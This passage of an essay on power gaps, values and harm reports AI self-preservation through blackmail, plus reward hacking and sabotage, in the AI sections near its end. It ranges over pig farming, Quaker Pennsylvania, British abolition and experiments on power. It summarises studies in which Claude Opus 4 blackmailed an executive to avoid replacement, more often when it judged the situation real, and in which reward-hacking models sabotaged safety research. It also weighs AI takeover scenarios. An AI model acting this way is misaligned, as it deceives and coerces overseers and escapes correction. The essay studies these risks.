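People also gain more from killing a pig than from killing a dog. Pigs grow fast and eat almost anything, so their meat is cheap, while dogs are expensive to feed and more useful as guards and companions. This can't be the whole explanation, because dogs are cheap enough to eat in some countries, and people who could easily afford other food still eat pork. But it may explain how the difference in affection began.

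Eating an animal may also lower people's regard for it. In a 2010 experiment, the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave some students dried beef and others nuts. The students who ate the beef then saw cows as less deserving of moral concern than the students who ate nuts did.

South Korea offers a comparison over time. In 2024, it passed a law that bans breeding and killing dogs for meat from 2027, after pet dogs became popular and most people stopped eating dog. As with whales, the ban came when few people would miss the product. South Koreans still eat more pork than any other meat, despite their growing concern for dogs.

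Concern for pigs sometimes costs people money. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters supported a ban on selling pork from farms that confine breeding sows in very small pens. When the rules took effect, prices of the affected cuts initially rose by about a fifth. These voters seem to have cared enough to give sows more room, but most still ate pork. The settler who left people in their valley but took their pasture made a similar choice.

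Pigs can also benefit from values that have nothing to do with concern for them. Observant Jews and Muslims, for example, don't eat pork, which spares many pigs.

### Quaker Pennsylvania

William Penn, a member of the pacifist Quaker sect, received Pennsylvania from the English king in 1681. The land was already his under English law, but he wrote to the Lenape, who lived there, that he wanted to settle it with their consent, and he bought land from them in a series of deeds. By tradition, they made a treaty of friendship at Shackamaxon in 1682, though no written copy survives. The two sides avoided war for more than 70 years. By contrast, the English in Virginia were fighting their neighbours within about two years of landing. New England's first major war came after 16 years, and the Dutch in New Netherland were at war with other Lenape-speaking peoples within 20 years.

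Penn had practical as well as moral reasons to buy the land. He needed to sell plots to settlers, and a plot was worth more if nobody would dispute its ownership. The Lenape also helped shape the peace. The historian Jean Soderlund argues in *Lenape Country* (2015) that long before Penn arrived they had worked out, from a position of strength, how to live and trade with Swedish and Dutch settlers on the Delaware, which makes Penn look less exceptional.

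Peace between the Lenape and the Pennsylvania colonists lasted even as the Lenape grew weaker. Pennsylvania had about 700 colonists in 1680, 18,000 in 1700 and 86,000 in 1740, while disease and migration reduced the number of Lenape. Colonists outnumbered them within about a decade of Penn's arrival. If a large power gap had been enough to start a war, war should have come much earlier.

Quaker values also affected how much power the colonists could use. The Quakers who controlled the colony's assembly refused to set up a regular militia, so settlers who wanted more land had no army to take it for them. In the raid-or-trade model, having to do the fighting themselves gave settlers a reason to negotiate.

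The next generation of Penns took land from the Lenape without fighting. Penn's son Thomas was in debt and wanted land he could sell. He later left the Quakers for the Church of England. In 1737, he and his agents produced a copy of an old, doubtful deed that gave the family as much land as a man could walk across in a day and a half. They had a path cleared and hired fast runners, one of whom covered more than 60 miles. The family took about 1,200 square miles in this "Walking Purchase". When the Lenape protested, the colony got the more powerful Iroquois to order them off the land in 1742.

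In 1755, after French and Native American forces destroyed a British army near what is now Pittsburgh, Lenape and Shawnee warriors attacked settlements across the frontier. In 1756, Pennsylvania declared war on the Lenape and offered money for scalps, including women's. Several Quakers resigned from the assembly rather than support the war. Others formed an association to make peace and backed the Lenape leader Teedyuscung when he complained about the Walking Purchase.

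In December 1763, frontier settlers called the Paxton Boys murdered 20 Conestoga people, who had lived peacefully under an agreement with Penn since 1701. They killed 14 of them in a Lancaster workhouse, where officials had put them for safety. Several hundred armed men then marched towards Philadelphia to kill other Native Americans sheltering there. The government protected those refugees, and some young Quakers even took up arms to help, but no court ever tried the killers.

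By then Quakers were a minority in their own colony, and most of the newcomers on the frontier didn't share their beliefs. The demand for land and the power gap had also grown. All three changes made harm more likely, so we can't conclude from Pennsylvania that the loss of Quaker values caused the violence. The long peace before 1755 is better evidence that values mattered, but the Lenape deserve some of the credit.

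### Britain and the slave trade

Penn owned slaves, but later Quakers were among the first people to campaign against slavery. In Britain, Methodists, Baptists and other Protestants outside the established Church campaigned with them. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most British colonies. Britain also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships, even though its naval power over the people it was protecting was as great as ever.

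Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

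Most of the 1.8% was business that Britain gave up, including its own slave trade (0.55%) and exports to its Caribbean colonies (0.54%). The patrols, diplomacy and legal work cost only 0.05%. Another 0.09% went to compensate slave owners, and the slaves received nothing. The listed items add up to 1.95%. The excess over the stated total equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, so that item may overlap with another. The estimates also depend on what would have happened to the trade if Britain had stayed in it, which nobody can know precisely.

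Slavery was still profitable for Britain when it abolished its slave trade in 1807. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising. This counts against the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain abandoned slavery because its sugar colonies were already in decline. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

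Concern for Africans was only part of the campaigners' motive. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was wrong but did very little about it, a gap the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Kaufmann and Pape think the campaigners acted because they believed God would punish England for slavery and other forms of corruption. The campaigners were also lucky that elections were close. The three largest dissenting churches had only about 6% of the adult population in the mid-1830s, but the main parties needed their votes.

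British naval patrols freed many people but did not end the Atlantic slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, or about 30 for every British life lost in the whole effort. But slavers could avoid capture by flying another country's flag, and about 525,000 people a decade still crossed the Atlantic as slaves between 1811 and 1850. The large drop came when Brazil enforced a ban in 1850, after British warships had attacked slave ships in its ports. The large power gap between Britain and Brazil helped Britain protect people, because Britain couldn't have done the same to France or the United States without risking a major war.

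Critics object that suppressing the slave trade also served the British Empire. French and American observers suspected at the time that Britain wanted an excuse to search their ships and control the seas. Britain attacked Lagos in 1851, partly to end its slave trade, and annexed it ten years later. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the campaign helped make armed intervention in the name of "civilisation" respectable. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) finds that Britain had to keep correcting its approach, and that this had far-reaching effects.

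Kaufmann and Pape reply that the West African bases were far from any valuable trade route, and that Lagos was the first with much commercial promise. The bases became useful in the 1880s, when European powers divided up Africa, but nobody could have foreseen that in 1807. This is a good answer to the claim that Britain started the campaign for the sake of empire, but not to the claim that the campaign later made conquest easier. Many Africans whom Britain had helped protect from slave traders came under its rule without their consent.

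British concern also had limits at home. Until 1846, import duties kept out most slave-grown sugar and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to remove this protection, and Britons bought more sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil while their navy was still chasing slave ships. But in 1850 the House of Commons voted down a proposal to withdraw the African squadron.

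### What concern cost, and whom it left out

Abolition is the only one of these cases in which a whole society clearly accepted a large loss to help people much weaker than itself. Parents give up far more for their infants, but Kaufmann and Pape found no other state that had given up nearly as much to help foreigners. Whaling countries voted for the moratorium when whales were worth little to most of them. South Korea banned dog meat after most people had stopped eating it, and tourists cover much of the cost of guarding mountain gorillas. Each case probably required some concern for the weaker side, but that concern rarely had to outweigh a large gain.

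These cases may still make concern look more effective than it usually is, because they are well known partly for the restraint people showed. The Spanish Crown was concerned enough about Indigenous Americans to issue the New Laws, but it gave way when the settlers rebelled.

Stronger groups also cared about some weaker ones and not others. Guards followed the gorillas that tourists came to see, and Hongi's people didn't use their muskets on their own kin as they did on others. British voters paid to stop the slave trade but kept buying sugar grown by slaves. Dogs are no better able to defend themselves than pigs are, so a difference in power can't explain why Americans protect dogs and eat pigs.

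## Whether power changes the values of those who hold it

The comparisons in the last two sections vary either power or values while the other stays roughly fixed. This method works only if gaining power doesn't change values. If rulers come to care less about people as they gain power over them, historians can't find a case in which only the power gap widened. Good values at the start would also be a poor guarantee, because whoever has them may lose them after becoming powerful.

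Even a small change in values could matter. In the settler model, the threshold of care is 0.08 when the power gap is large, so a settler with a weight of care of 0.1 leaves the valley alone. Suppose the weapons and allies that gave him his advantage also make him think less of the inhabitants, and his weight of care falls to 0.05. He now takes the valley, and anyone who predicted his behavior from his earlier values would have been wrong.

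The earlier comparisons are still useful despite this objection, but it changes what they measure. The deaths that followed when Ngāpuhi acquired muskets reflect all the effects of the muskets, including any change in how Ngāpuhi regarded their enemies. Someone deciding whether to arm a tribe would want to know that total effect. But they couldn't learn from it whether a tribe that cared more about its enemies at the start would have kept caring about them.

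### Corruption, revelation and selection

Power and bad values can go together for several reasons. Power may *corrupt* people, lowering their weight of care. It may instead *reveal* what they were like all along. The indifferent settler behaves just like the settler with some care until he has the large gap, and then he attacks. His weight of care was zero from the beginning, though his neighbours might say that power had changed him. In a stronger version of this idea, power *amplifies* existing tendencies, making considerate people more considerate and selfish people more selfish. Finally, there may be a *selection* effect, if people who want power for bad ends try harder to get it.

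| Mechanism | Weight of care | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Falls as power grows | Limits on power, or checks that last as long as the power does |
| Revelation | Stays the same but starts to affect the outcome | Learning what people care about before they gain power |
| Amplification | Rises in some people and falls in others | The same, with more to gain from choosing well |
| Selection | Was already low in those who gained power | Choosing power holders in some other way |

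Of these explanations, only corruption, where power makes the holder's values worse, directly undermines a policy of giving power to those with good values. The others make the policy harder to carry out, since people with bad values may behave well until they have power.

### Supervisors, chairs and essays

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis ran an early experiment on corruption in which 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated company. Half could give raises, cut pay or transfer workers, and the other half could only persuade. According to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), the students with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. They also rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did, and only 35% wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79%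 of the others.

The figure for persuasion is weak evidence, because the supervisors without special powers could only persuade. The powerful supervisors' lower regard for the workers is more interesting. Supervisors without special powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. A boss who controls someone's pay may conclude that the person works only for the pay, and so think less of them. But each group had about 14 students, so the difference over the coffee is six people.

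MacLellan found no published replication of Kipnis's study, so he ran a small pilot for his undergraduate thesis. Across 28 attempts at leadership, his participants rarely used institutional power, and having it made no obvious difference to how they rated their subordinates. The pilot doesn't support Kipnis's findings, but it is too small to refute them.

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) expected power's effect to depend on the person. They used a questionnaire to pick out "communal" students, who respond to other people's needs, and "exchange" students, who expect a return for what they give. To make some of the students think of power, they seated them in a professor's chair and the others in the visitor's chair. Each student then divided a set of tasks between themselves and someone who hadn't arrived. In the professor's chair, exchange students left more of the work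 to the absent person, while communal students took more of it themselves.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, reached a similar conclusion with 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. They measured *moral identity*, which is how important being caring, fair and so on is to someone's sense of self. In the undergraduate test, as described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool of 500. More points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but the pool would close if the group took too many. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5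 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

Both results support amplification. They also share a weakness, because a chair or an essay reminds people of power without giving them any.

### Leaders with real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people actual power over other people's pay. In their first experiment, they randomly appointed 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school as leaders, so any effect of power could not be due to the kind of people who become leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers and chose from either three or four options.

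| Option | Leader's change in points | Followers' total change |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| Antisocial | +50 | −60 |
| Very antisocial (only with four options) | +150 | −180 |

Leaders who chose the remaining option lost 10 points and helped their followers. Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of choosing an antisocial option. The chance rose to 61% with three followers and three options, 59% with one follower and four options, and 78% with three followers and four options.

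A leader who moves from the default to either antisocial option gains 5 points for every 6 the followers lose. In the settler model, this makes the threshold of care 5/6 in every condition, so a leader with a fixed weight of care choosing between the default and an antisocial option should have chosen the same way in all of them. One explanation for the difference between conditions is that power lowered the leaders' weight of care, but two others need no such change. Taking 20 points from each of three followers may feel less cruel than taking 60 from one. A leader may also refuse to break a rule for 50 points but agree for 150.

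The second experiment followed 168 leaders over time. Before appointing anyone, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the antisocial option. Every leader then made five decisions with one follower and three options. A randomly chosen group of 72 received two more followers for the next five decisions and a fourth option for the last five. In this group, the predicted chance of making an antisocial choice all five times rose from 20% in the first set of decisions to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. It stayed at 13–15% among the other leaders. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 19% of those who gained power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 47% of those who didn't gain power.

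Leaders who scored high on honesty started out behaving better, but the researchers found no sign that power affected them less. This finding conflicts with the results on moral identity, and is probably the better evidence because real money was at stake. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

Most of the change came when the leaders gained an option worth three times as much, so temptation may explain the change as well as corruption does. A leader who would always have taken 150 points at the followers' expense had no chance to do so until the last five decisions.

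Evidence from outside the laboratory also shows that accountability alone can change behaviour. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used random audits of Brazilian towns to compare mayors who could run for re-election with mayors who could not, and found that the first group misappropriated 27% less. Both groups had won the same kind of office, so the most natural explanation is that voters restrained the mayors who could run again.

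### Which results have held up

Many experiments on power use *priming*, which means exposing people to a cue and measuring what they do afterwards. Confidence in subtle primes has collapsed. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews Bargh's claim that students walked more slowly after working with words about old age. Independent studies that fixed their methods in advance largely failed to reproduce it. In the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), many laboratories repeated a study in which sentences about hostility had made people see a stranger as more hostile. Any effect was too small to detect in practice, and one of the two measures moved slightly in the opposite direction. Neither effect involved power, but the professor's chair is a cue of the same general kind, so the result of that experiment is doubtful until someone repeats it with a large sample.

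Essays about feeling powerful are less subtle, so participants may guess what the researchers expect, as Sturm and Antonakis (2014) warn in *Interpersonal Power*. *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (2017) questions whether researchers can use such essays to study power and self-control at all. Also, if an experiment compares people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, the difference may come from the powerless group. This is one reason Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed the control conditions that researchers use.

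In a famous 2010 study of hypocrisy, Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky reported that powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than less powerful people did, but also cheated more themselves. Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in many other papers. According to *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Lammers says that an investigating committee cleared the 2010 paper.

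The best summary of the experiments on helpfulness is a meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which pooled 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants in total. It found no significant average effect of temporary feelings of power on helping and sharing. The effect did not clearly depend on how those feelings were induced, but it did depend on whether other people could see the behaviour. Amplification would produce an average near zero if power made some people kinder and others more selfish, but the average would also be near zero if the methods had no effect.

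Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 results on the theory that power makes people pursue rewards more and restrain themselves less. Feeling powerful predicted behaviour better than actually having power. Actual power affected behaviour partly by making people feel powerful, but it also had an opposite, direct effect that made them more restrained.

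Newer studies of power also have mixed results. *Being the boss* describes a field experiment in which, on half of ten working days, 108 managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. The researchers compared each manager's days with and without the exercise, so differences in character between managers can't explain the results. They call the results largely in line with Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt. But in *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to damage their own reputation to help others.

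Researchers who study power often cite a 2012 study in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. But a review of more than 1,100 results, described in Kara-Yakoubian (2025), *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis*, found a small difference in the opposite direction.

Together, the experiments make it likely that people with more power over others, and more to gain from it, will more often use it selfishly. They give much weaker evidence that power makes people care less about others. None lasted long enough to show what decades of rule do to a person, so corruption outside the laboratory could be much worse.

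### Who seeks power

The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, often cited as proof that power corrupts, partly shows what people will do when an authority asks them. Student "guards" mistreated student "prisoners", but the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. The volunteers may also have been unusual. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) placed two versions of the original advertisement, only one of which mentioned prison life. Students who answered the prison version were, on average, more aggressive and less empathetic than those who answered the other.

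Selection can favour honest people as well as dishonest ones. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) paid Indian students according to dice rolls the students reported themselves, and those who appeared to cheat were more interested in government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is rare, and found that the more honest students wanted to work for the government. A likely explanation is that a corrupt office attracts people who hope to profit from it. If so, limits on what officials can take would restrain them and also attract more honest people to the job.

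Conquest would then have attracted a particular kind of person. The men who sailed with Cortés and Pizarro had chosen a dangerous venture that paid off only if they took things from other people. We can therefore infer little from their cruelty about how the same power would have affected the average Spaniard.

### The debate at Valladolid

Rulers also have reasons to change their beliefs about people they have already harmed. In 1550, Charles V ordered a halt to new conquests in the Americas until a panel of theologians and jurists had considered whether such conquests were just. The panel met at Valladolid that year and the next, and heard Las Casas, the friar whose campaign had led to the New Laws, and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle who had never been to the Americas.

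Sepúlveda gave four reasons why war against Indigenous Americans was just. He argued that Indigenous people were barbarians whom Aristotle would have classed as natural slaves, so wiser people should govern them. He also argued that they committed crimes against nature, such as idolatry and human sacrifice, that war would save the victims of those sacrifices, and that it would make preaching Christianity easier. Las Casas answered that Indigenous people had cities, laws and arts, that a war to prevent human sacrifice would kill more innocent people than it saved, and that nobody can be converted by force. The panel that heard their arguments gave no collective verdict, and each man claimed to have won.

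By then Spain had held the Aztec capital for almost 30 years, so these arguments can't have caused its conquest. The settlers did find them useful, and in 1554 Mexico City's council voted to send Sepúlveda jewels and clothing worth 200 pesos. But the idea of natural slavery wasn't invented to excuse Cortés, because the Scottish theologian John Mair had applied it to the people of the Caribbean in 1510, when Spaniards already ruled several islands but hadn't reached Mexico.

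Sepúlveda claimed that Spanish rule was good for Indigenous people, not that their welfare counted for nothing. In the model, believing this reduces the loss (L) that the stronger party thinks it is causing, but doesn't change its weight of care (w). If the settler convinces himself that the inhabitants would lose only 50 by leaving the valley, the threshold of care above which he leaves them alone doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. A settler with a weight of 0.1 would then take the valley, when he otherwise wouldn't have. A false belief about the victims can therefore lead to the same harm as a lack of concern for them.

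### Animals that people eat

Experiments on eating meat show this change in belief more directly. Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate 32 animals, and people credited the animals they considered edible with less mind. Because people might simply prefer to eat simple animals, the researchers then described a cow or a sheep to meat eaters as either living in a field or bound for slaughter. Participants credited the same animal with fewer mental capacities when it was bound for slaughter. In a third study, people who expected to eat meat soon also credited the animal with less mind than people who expected to eat fruit.

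Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) studied how people judged a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, an animal they knew nothing about. Participants who read that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer, and felt less concern for it, than other participants did. It made no difference whether the local people killed the animals or found them already dead, so guilt about killing can't be the whole explanation.

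These effects are small and short-term. Participants had the same power over cows in every condition, and only the animal's usefulness to people changed. This suggests that benefiting from a harm, more than being powerful, leads people to think less of the victims. Power matters indirectly, because only a party that can do the harm can benefit from it.

### When aims come before power

Values can also determine who becomes powerful. Hitler told his generals in February 1933, days after taking office, that he wanted to conquer living space in the east. Germany's military spending then rose from a small share of national income to nearly a fifth by 1938. He therefore wanted to attack Germany's neighbours before the military gap between them widened, although he could have done little without an army.

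The person who builds up power can also be different from the person who uses it. Frederick William I of Prussia doubled his army to about 80,000 men, filled his treasury and mostly stayed out of wars. His son Frederick II inherited the army and the treasury in May 1740 and invaded the Austrian province of Silesia that December. He later listed both among his reasons, along with a wish to make a name for himself. A change of ruler can therefore have the same effect on a powerful state's neighbours as power corrupting the existing ruler.

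### What could happen in an AI system

Several of these mechanisms seem to depend on human feelings and on parts of human biology that AI systems lack, such as testosterone. University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment with 206 people on another human mechanism, in which power makes people already prone to narcissism more narcissistic. An AI system might imitate an arrogant ruler because its training data contain many of them, but that would be a different process from becoming prouder itself.

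A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed while people use it. Giving the model access to a bank account doesn't change them the way years in office might change a person. Something closer to human corruption could occur if the model kept learning while in use. Whenever it got better results by overriding people, training would reinforce the habit, even if the model had no feeling of power.

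Training can also change a system's abilities and its goals together. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). As a model learned to cheat on programming tasks from the company's actual training, it also began to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely kept misbehavior from spreading beyond the cheating itself, which continued.

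The two experiments show that developers can damage an AI system's values while trying to improve its skills. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable version of a well-behaved model will have the same values as the version it tested. The experiments don't show that power corrupts AI systems, because the models gained no power over anyone.

Power can reveal the values an agent already had, and this can happen with any system, human or not, that behaves differently when it can get away with more. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so something else may explain part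 of the difference. Still, if a system can recognise a test, its good behaviour in that test is weak evidence about what it would do with real power.

Some of the models in that study wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, without a justification like Sepúlveda's that the victim would be better off. Their written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. But the need to justify harm is one of the few things that restrain people, and a system that can do harm without first justifying it would lack that restraint.

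AI systems could be selected in two ways. Developers keep the versions that score well, which favours systems that only appear to have good values as well as systems that have them. And if many AI agents with different goals operate at once, those that gather money, computing power and influence will become more powerful than the rest. Even if power never changed any agent's goals, the most powerful agents would be an unrepresentative group, as the conquistadors were.

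## Which findings carry over to AI

Competition could select AI agents much as conquest selected the conquistadors, but that similarity doesn't mean the rest of the history applies to AI. For example, the conquistadors also carried smallpox, and computer programs can't.

A finding from history carries over to AI if the mechanism that caused or prevented harm would also apply to AI. We can test this by identifying the mechanism and the conditions it depended on, then checking whether those conditions would hold for AI.

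| Earlier case | Mechanism | Condition it needed | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musket wars | A new advantage made old enemies easy to defeat | The stronger side already wanted something at the other's expense | Only if its goals conflict with people's |
| Forced labour on Hispaniola | Settlers used up their workers | They needed labour at once and had no stake in the workers' future | Possibly, if AI systems need people only for a while |
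| Epidemics in the Americas | Germs reached people without immunity | Biological contact | No, though AI could do other harm that nobody foresees |
| Loss of forests | Farmers took land that other species lived on | Both needed the same land, and the farmers gave the animals little weight | Partly: AI already uses land and electricity, but its weight of care is uncertain |
| Chimpanzee raids | Males attacked when they ran almost no risk | Hostility between groups, probably a product of natural selection | Not by the same route |
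| Recovery of mountain gorillas | Guards and vets kept them alive | Tourists and donors wanted living gorillas | Only if AI systems care about people or gain from their survival |

A "no" in the last column removes only one of the reasons to expect harm. The test also depends on getting the history right. If potatoes did more than muskets to make the Māori wars deadly, the lesson for AI is partly about capability that everyone gains, and keeping the power gap narrow might not help much.

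### Trade with ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans often hear that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for AI Impacts, disputes the implication that ants have nothing to offer, or nothing that humans couldn't simply take. Grace argues that humans can't take an ant's labour by force, and that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and chasing other insects off crops.

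She estimates what it would cost to hire them. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to make the job more attractive than foraging. To estimate their output, she assumes a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, or about 70 grams a day. That is probably more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, and human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. She guesses that a million ants could do well over $5 of work a day.

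Grace doesn't say how many ants were in the colony that ate the bandicoot, and a cafeteria might not want ants on its floor however cheap their work was. But her argument only requires ants to be worth hiring for one job, and she lists many possible jobs.

In her view, humans can't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, and ants may lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AI systems can talk to people, so the main obstacle to trade with ants wouldn't exist between humans and AI.

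This answers the comparison with ants well, but not the one with colonised peoples. Colonists and Native Americans could communicate, and they traded furs, deerskins and other goods for generations. Massachusetts accepted wampum, the shell beads of its Native neighbours, as money for a time. The settlers still took most of the land. Communication makes a bargain possible, but the weaker side also needs some way to get good terms and make the stronger side keep its word.

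### When people stop being useful

Grace accepts that people could become less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that humans can. But she argues that AI might become very powerful well before that point, and that humans might remain useful for a range of niche tasks for a while.

Some optimists appeal to *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The stronger party gains by concentrating on the work where its lead is greatest and buying the rest from the weaker one. But this shows only that trading can be better than leaving each other alone. The stronger party might still gain more by taking what the weaker one has.

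Suppose the settler is indifferent and has the large power gap, but buys food from the inhabitants in a trade worth 9 to him. Driving them out would end the trade, so his gain from taking the valley falls from 10 to 1. That is less than the 2 he would lose by overcoming them, so he leaves them alone. He then buys machines that produce nearly all of that food, which reduces the trade's worth to 3. His gain from taking the valley rises to 7, more than the 2 he would lose, so he takes it.

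AI systems could replace human workers faster than settlers replaced the people who supplied them. The Spaniards on Hispaniola needed Taíno labour partly because so few Spaniards had crossed the ocean, whereas an AI system that needs more workers may be able to run more copies of itself. People also need food, space and breathable air. If their work is worth less to the AI than the land and energy they use, trade gives it no reason to keep them alive.

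Being useful to a stronger agent also doesn't guarantee safety. Pigs are extremely useful to humans, but mostly for their meat, so humans kill them. The encomenderos needed their workers but still worked many of them to death, because their grants would soon run out. An AI system that expects to replace its human workers within a few years would be in a similar position. The niche uses Grace describes might therefore protect people for a time without giving the AI much reason to treat them well.

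### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

A broader argument for optimism is that agents with different goals that share a world mostly settle into one of three stable and fairly harmless relationships. This argument doesn't require people to be useful.

The first is mutualism, in which both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch more rodents near the monkeys. Humans could wipe out many bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. The second is avoidance. Swimmers move away from jellyfish, and rival gangs often look for new customers instead of fighting to the death. The third is indifference, which is how humans treat plankton. On this argument, even an AI with unintended goals would probably cooperate with people, keep out of their way or ignore them. Supporters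 admit that indifference has been terrible for many rainforest species.

They also respond to the worry that AI will be far more capable than any earlier agent. They see no reason to expect this to make destruction more likely, because greater capability would make it easier for AI to destroy humans but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them.

That doesn't follow, even if both costs fall by the same proportion. Suppose an indifferent settler can either fight to take the valley, worth 60 to him, or dig canals to use the empty plain, worth 50.

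| Option | Worth | Cost at first | Net value at first | Cost after a 90% fall | Net value after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the valley | 60 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 56 |
| Use the plain | 50 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 48 |

At first, he leaves the inhabitants alone because fighting costs 20 more than digging, and the valley is worth only 10 more than the plain. After both costs fall by 90%, fighting costs only 2 more, so he takes the valley. When both costs are small, the choice depends mostly on which option gives the stronger party more of what it wants.

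Capability could still help the inhabitants by making the plain as good as the valley, as cheap irrigation nearly did in an earlier example. Supporters are right that capability alone doesn't determine the result. But if we don't know whether capability makes harm more or less likely, we can't conclude that the two effects cancel out. Sparing people may also take resources every year, while removing them takes resources only once, which gives an agent that plans far ahead more reason to remove them.

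Supporters add that weak groups often fight back hard enough that destroying them isn't worth it. That was true of Māori tribes once they had rebuilt their villages to withstand gunfire, but much less true of the Moriori. The defence gets weaker as the power gap widens.

### Counting plankton

The claim that harmless relationships are normal depends on how one counts them. Humans ignore an enormous number of marine species, far more than all the mammal species they have ever met. If each species counts once, a plankton species that no one has ever noticed counts as much as a forest animal that farmers have driven from its home.

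Suppose humans share a planet with 100 species. Humans want nothing from the places where 95 of them live, and all 95 are fine. The other five live on good farmland, and four of them die out. The overall extinction rate is 4%, but it is 80% among species whose land humans want, so the overall rate greatly understates the risk to those species.

Humans would probably be more like the forest animals. AI systems run on computers built near people and supplied by the same power stations, so an AI that wanted more computing power would need some of the things people need. It would start by getting them on Earth, though it might eventually get them elsewhere, perhaps in space.

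A count of present-day species also omits the ones humans have wiped out. Humans have had powerful technology for only a few centuries, so some relationships that look stable may not last.

Supporters also accept some outcomes that most people would resist. They suggest that an AI might "domesticate" humans, and point out that domesticated Bengal cats don't have to look for food. Domestication has also made pigs very numerous, but people raise most of them for slaughter. A species can survive, and even have a huge population, while its members live terrible lives.

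### How AI differs from earlier powers

AI systems learn much of what they know and value from the people they might come to dominate, whereas colonisers such as Cortés grew up outside the cultures they conquered. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and developers then train them further to be helpful and considerate. This makes the comparison with colonisers less worrying. But a model's training data may include Sepúlveda's defence of the Spanish conquest as well as Las Casas's criticism of it, and the model may learn to write about kindness without giving people's welfare much weight when it acts.

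Humans share about 98% of their DNA with chimpanzees, but this common origin has done little to protect them. Jane Goodall spent much of her life defending chimpanzees, while most people have other priorities. Her concern doesn't seem to have come from unusual intelligence, since brilliant mathematicians don't generally become conservationists.

Humans also act first. Developers can test an AI system, retrain it, pause its training or decide not to build it, whereas the Taíno had no say in whether Columbus sailed or what his crew were like. This is probably the most important difference in humanity's favour, because the weaker side has never before had a chance to shape the stronger one in advance. The advantage helps much less if companies are racing each other or if dangerous systems pass their tests, and it ends once a system can prevent people from changing it.

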